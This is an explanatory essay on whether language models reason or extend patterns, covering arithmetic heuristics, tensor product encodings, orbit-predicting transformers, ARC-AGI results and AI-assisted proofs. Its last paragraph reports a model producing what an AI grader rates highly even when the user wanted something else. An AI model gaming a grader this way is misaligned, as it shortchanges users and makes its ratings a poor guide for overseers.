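Several units can produce the right answer together even if none of them singles it out. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 140 to 165, and a third favours results ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets support from all three, so it has the highest total.

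When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. In another model, Pythia, switching off 25 units per layer whose patterns fitted the problem at hand reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign of a general method replacing the heuristics, unlike in the small network, where the circular method had replaced memorised answers.

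Problems the model got wrong had more relevant units than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. On average, though, these units supported the right answer slightly less when the model was wrong. Some units also failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a similar split in one of the company's models. One path estimates the sum, and a parallel path computes its last digit. If the first path narrows 36 + 59 to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a 5, the answer must be 95.

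People don't add this way, but it isn't guesswork. If the estimate always narrowed the sum to ten consecutive numbers and the last digit were always right, the two paths together would add exactly. The small network also reaches its answer by adding up the support from several periodic patterns. Its method is a rule because every pattern applies to every input and the total always favours the right answer. The heuristics in Llama 3 8B don't cover every case, and nothing guarantees that the right answer will get the most support. Llama's method fits pattern extrapolation better than rule use, although it goes well beyond memorising sums.

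The finding may not apply to all language models. Llama 3 8B receives any number up to 1,000 as a single unit of text, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that the school method works on. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. They also studied only answers given immediately, without the written steps that reasoning models use.

### Can one equation replace a network's encoding?

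Paul Smolensky responded to the systematicity argument by proposing a network design that gives each word's role its own vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-authored, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at the same design through training.

A network that only added up the vectors of the words could not tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because the sum is the same in any order. A tensor product representation avoids this by first combining each part, called a filler, with its position, called a role:

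encoding = W × (the sum over all parts of filler ⊗ role) + b

The symbol ⊗ means that each number in the filler's vector is multiplied by each number in the role's vector. For a two-letter example, let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Leaving out W and b for now, we get

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)
AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

Without the roles, both pairs would come to 4. The matrix W then stretches and rotates the result, and the vector b shifts it. The final numbers usually look meaningless to a person, but one can still recover the order of the letters from them.

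To test a network, McCoy and colleagues choose a set of roles and fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's results match the network's encodings as closely as possible. They then replace the network's encoding of a new input with the equation's result and let the rest of the network produce the answer. If the answers are still right, the equation has captured everything the rest of the network needs.

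They began with small networks that reverse a list of up to six letters. With roles that counted each letter's position from both ends, the equation preserved at least 99.98% of the answers in all ten networks. With a single role for every letter, it did very badly. Having many numbers to adjust doesn't alone explain this success, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours did worse, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21. The equation also rules out most ways of encoding lists. If roles count from the left, for example, the encoding of QMZ, minus that of QS, plus that of VS, must equal the encoding of VMZ.

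McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a new network to reconstruct a list or sentence from the model's vector for the full stop at its end. When they gave this network the equation's result instead, it did about as well or better. For complex sentences, with vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the network's accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the models follow the structure only approximately and that the equation supplies a cleaner version.

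This part of the study shows that the structure is present in all seven models, but not that they use it, because a newly trained network read it out. To test whether a model uses it, the team had GPT-OSS itself produce the answers on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, running short programs and putting sentences into the passive. They replaced its encodings of the changing part of each prompt, at every word and in all 25 layers. When the roles suited the task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the unaltered model's. The equation had to include earlier words in the encoding of each word, so GPT-OSS seems to record how the parts of the input relate.

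### Moving an adjective inside the model

If an encoding is a sum of parts, researchers should be able to replace one part with another. In "The spy helped the clever poet", "clever" describes the poet, the object of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues make it describe the spy, the subject, by subtracting the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object and adding the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as it would to "The clever spy helped the poet".

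The table shows how often edits of this kind produced the intended answer.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |
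| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

Moving a relative clause can also require a verb in the output to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS usually made that change. Editing a word's encoding alone was nearly enough to replace the word, but moving a word worked much less well unless the team also edited the encodings of other words. Edits that followed the sentence's structure succeeded far more often than edits that followed only word order. These results are stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the model's answers changed as the proposed structure predicts.

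The equation might still have stored "clever as an adjective of the subject" as a separate item, unrelated to "clever" in other roles. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs of fillers and roles while fitting the equation. For instance, they left out every list with C in third place, then tested the equation on such lists. If each pair were a separate item, the equation could only place the letters from the withheld pairs at random in the remaining positions. With n such letters, that would succeed once in n! attempts, or one time in six for three letters. The equation did much better than this for every network except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one type of small network.

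The team withheld these pairs from the fit, but not from the networks' training. The result therefore shows that the networks encode the same word consistently across roles, but not that they can handle combinations absent from their training data. McCoy and colleagues make this point, citing networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce structured encodings only for the combinations in the training data.

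### What structured encodings leave open

The equation describes how a network stores its input, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to explain how the network creates or uses these encodings. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, the equation records which number is in which place, but it doesn't multiply 3 by −4. Other parts of GPT-OSS have to do that, and the team left those parts unchanged. They could follow the rules of arithmetic or use a collection of heuristics like those in Llama 3 8B, and neatly separated numbers would be useful in both cases.

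The researchers also had to propose the roles in advance, and a successful equation may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. For example, a scheme that counts positions from both ends can match one that counts only from the left. The tasks had a limited range of forms, and GPT-OSS was the only large model whose own answers the team tested. A companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang, 2026), shows that the same equation can explain why several existing methods work, including probes and patching. This makes the proposal more plausible but doesn't address the operations either.

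McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. Their results undermine the view that a network's knowledge of a sentence is just an unstructured mass of associations. The results are still compatible with pattern extrapolation, which is a claim about how a model gets from the question to the answer, because a model can extend patterns from well-organised inputs.

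### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The prompts given to GPT-OSS contained the structure of the task, but a scientific law has to be inferred from data that don't include it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer would infer such a law after training on ten million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

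The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised from the new examples. They did this rather than use probes because many different quantities may be readable from a network, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. A model that already worked with Newton's quantities should need only a few examples to predict forces. But when they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

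They also trained the model on forces from a larger set of systems and used a search program to find the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of systems, the program returned five different formulas, all of them wrong, and three did not contain the distance. The program recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had direct access to the masses and positions.

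Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, since all five describe the predictions of the same model, and a search program can return almost anything when no simple formula fits. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the model couldn't infer the mass from the positions. The team partly allowed for this by giving the model two forces from each test system. In another run they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the model still failed. The wrong forces therefore suggest more strongly than the formulas do that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse.

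The team found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained to predict moves chose legal ones more than 99% of the time. When the team trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently encoded little more than what it needed to predict the next move. The earlier training still helped with new questions about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

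### Kepler's rule or Newton's?

A model could also predict the orbits very well without computing any forces, by fitting an ellipse to each planet's past positions and continuing along it. This would work because Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described before Newton. As with the even numbers, more than one rule fits the training data.

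In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the set-up determine which rule a transformer learns. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to show that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and trained probes with which to look for forces and the dimensions of the ellipse.

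| Past positions available | Variation in forces explained by a probe | Variation in ellipse dimensions explained by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

and the acceleration comes from the force. They are a poor basis for fitting an ellipse, which is easier with a long stretch of the orbit. The networks that saw more positions also predicted more accurately, so training had no reason to prefer forces when both methods were available.

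These results weaken any claim that transformers cannot learn Newton's law, but Liu and colleagues made the task easier by using the same solar mass for every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original experiment the sun's mass varied, and a network would have needed to work it out from the motion. Liu and colleagues also supplied part of the answer by hiding the earlier positions.

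Liu and colleagues describe the networks that fit ellipses as curve-fitters, bound to the kinds of orbit they trained on. But the ellipse is an exact rule for a single planet circling a heavy sun. It fails if, for instance, a second large body pulls on the planet, while Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues did not test their networks on such a change. They also only read the internal states, so the network with two positions may contain the force without using it. They could test this by editing the force inside the network, as McCoy and colleagues did with "clever", and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes to match.

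## Does success on new problems refute the claim?

McCoy and colleagues edited the internal states of GPT-OSS, but researchers outside the companies cannot do this with the leading commercial models, so nearly all the evidence about those models comes from what they can do. A correct answer is weak evidence of generalisation if the training data may have contained a similar one. But in 2026, models did well on puzzles whose answers they could not have learned beforehand, and they resolved mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

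### Puzzles that each have their own rule

The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI tests in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. In a made-up example, every first grid might contain several blue shapes and a red dot, and in every second grid the largest shape has turned red. The next task has a different rule, and the organisers do not publish the tasks they use for scoring, so memorised answers don't help.

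A few examples never determine a rule by themselves, as the copying network showed. The designers try to address this by relying only on "core knowledge", basic notions, such as objects and counting, that nearly everyone has. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI".

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games instead of pairs of grids. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions they need, which makes trying everything a poor strategy. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games.

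The earliest scores in the table come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the late 2025 scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

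| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, in a loop that revises its solutions | 54% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | – | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |
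| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best entry in that year's public contest scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% the year before. Leaked tasks are unlikely to explain the rise, because the winning entries can run offline and be tested without sending the private tasks to a company's servers.

Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. Lake and Baroni's network did well on new languages partly because its training included rules of similar form. A company could likewise train a model on thousands of generated grid puzzles or small games, and outsiders don't know how much of this practice the leading models have had. ARC Prize also notes that its games have deterministic, closed-ended rules, unlike much of the real world. The scores therefore rule out remembered answers, but not familiarity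 with the kinds of rule puzzle designers tend to invent.

Even so, GPT-6 Astra found the rules of each game quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games. On 96% of levels, the model in the adapted set-up used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. A system that only repeated moves from similar games would probably waste many actions finding out what the controls did.

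### The same model with a better memory

GPT-6 Astra's two scores in the table come from the same weights but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, while the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness supplies no solutions, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is misleading when it suggests that the model deserves little credit for the higher score.

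People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted harness arguably gives a fairer comparison with them. The lower score then looks more like a limit on performance than a missing ability. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all the same way.

ARC Prize also ran the model with a sandbox in which it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

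Without the sandbox, the model kept notes in its own shorthand. For instance, the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" lists changes to two mechanisms in the order the model should make them. Marcus (2026) had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* he found this "extraordinarily" vindicating. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is.

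In the standard harness, only the notes carried over, so the model's later moves must have depended on them unless it worked out the game afresh from the screen each time. Relying on notes in this way is close to applying an explicit rule. Marcus, a well-known critic of neural networks, accepts that the system builds and uses symbolic models in at least some cases. To test robustness, researchers could change one rule in a game the model had already mastered, much as Fascendini and colleagues altered familiar riddles.

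### Proofs that did not exist before

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files, several proof checkers had accepted the argument, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis itself.

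Alpöge says the work started from an old proof by Stepanov of a related theorem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method needs a function that is zero several times over at one point, as x² is zero twice at x = 0, where its slope is also zero. Whole numbers have no slopes, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge found a simpler problem in which two ideas, one of them new, could be combined, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes.

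Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, in areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it proposed chaining together about √X theta lifts, which are an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. When X is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Alpöge released the proof before fully understanding it.

An earlier attempt suggests that this guidance mattered. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved a known result about how often the hypothesis holds. The two attempts may have differed in model and effort, so comparing them does not isolate Alpöge's contribution.

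It is also too early to know how original the proof is. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove, though the Lean proof does. It also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, which should help mathematicians separate the new ideas from the old.

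The model did a larger share of the work on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space whose points the operator never sends outside that part. For example, the axis of a rotation in three dimensions is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles work much as in ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

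On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model, while its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, which passed three checkers, and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had published such operators, but only on more general Banach spaces.

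Two preprints from 2023 had argued that every operator on a Hilbert space does have such a subspace. If the model's training data included them, it could have given the wrong answer by repeating their claim.

### What a checker can and cannot supply

A model that works with a proof checker can succeed far more often than the same model can by itself. If each independent attempt is right with probability p and a checker recognises a right answer, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

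1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right is 99.3%. A checker needs the right answer to appear only once, whereas voting needs it to be the most common answer. A user who asked once and had no checker would get a right answer one time in a hundred.

Checking also stops small errors from adding up. A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a thousand steps without a mistake in fewer than one in 10⁴⁵ attempts. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the solver tries again, the thousand steps take 1,000/0.9 ≈ 1,111 tries in total.

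That calculation assumes the solver already has a plan. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it helps to prove the theorem. If there were ten valid steps to choose from at each of 50 stages, and only one path led to the theorem, a blind search would face 10⁵⁰ paths. A checker can therefore compensate for slips in carrying out a plan, but the plan has to come from something else.

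In a test by Anthropic, how far such a search got depended heavily on the model. The Chinese technology site DoNews reports in *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026) that 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in nearly 30 hours. The same number of agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had finished 26% after 18 hours and 27% after 30, then stalled. People had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this is evidence about carrying out a long argument rather than discovering one.

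Other problems come with a checker of their own. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 is about maps given by polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

The Jacobian determinant of this map, which measures how much it stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere, and the map (x, y) → (x, y − x²) reverses it. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be reversed by another polynomial map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes how Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional polynomial map that has such a determinant but cannot be reversed. The map was very hard to find, but anyone can check it by calculating its determinant and finding two points that it sends to the same place.

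The example pairs in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provide a weaker check. A program that gives the wrong output for any of them is certainly wrong, and many of the best systems of 2025 used this check to revise their solutions. But a program can fit all the examples and still follow the wrong rule.

Some successes may not have needed an outside checker. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem "in one shot" in May 2026. If that means a single attempt without feedback, the model must have done any checking itself.

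### Does recombining known ideas count as reasoning?

No model could have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them. This refutes the crudest form of the claim, that models can only reproduce solutions from their training data. Critics can still make the narrower claim that the model extends patterns, and that the system follows the rules of logic only because Lean checks the proofs. The literature already contained Stepanov's method, theta lifts, and operators without invariant subspaces on other spaces. A model might combine such pieces in ways that resemble earlier mathematics, while Lean rejects the combinations that don't work.

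But this also describes much human mathematics. Alpöge started from an analogy with a known proof, and mathematicians often try ideas that fail. If combining known techniques and checking the result counts as reasoning in a person, critics have to explain what the model lacks.

Their best answer is to point to how reliable the model is when nothing outside it corrects its mistakes. A model that applies rules wherever they hold should get its own steps right about as often in unfamiliar parts of an argument as in familiar ones. A record of which steps Lean rejected would be direct evidence on this, and would be more informative than the finished proof, which omits the failed attempts.

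Reliance on checkers also helps explain how such success can coexist with elementary errors. A model answers an altered riddle once, with no checker to show that it has wrongly assumed a trick. Many everyday requests also lack a checker. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. Marcus similarly expects the best results where answers can be verified and more trouble with open-ended tasks.

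Training may widen this gap. Mowshowitz also finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If companies train models on such ratings, the features that earn high ratings can become a shortcut. A proof checker leaves much less room for this because it rejects proofs that merely look convincing.
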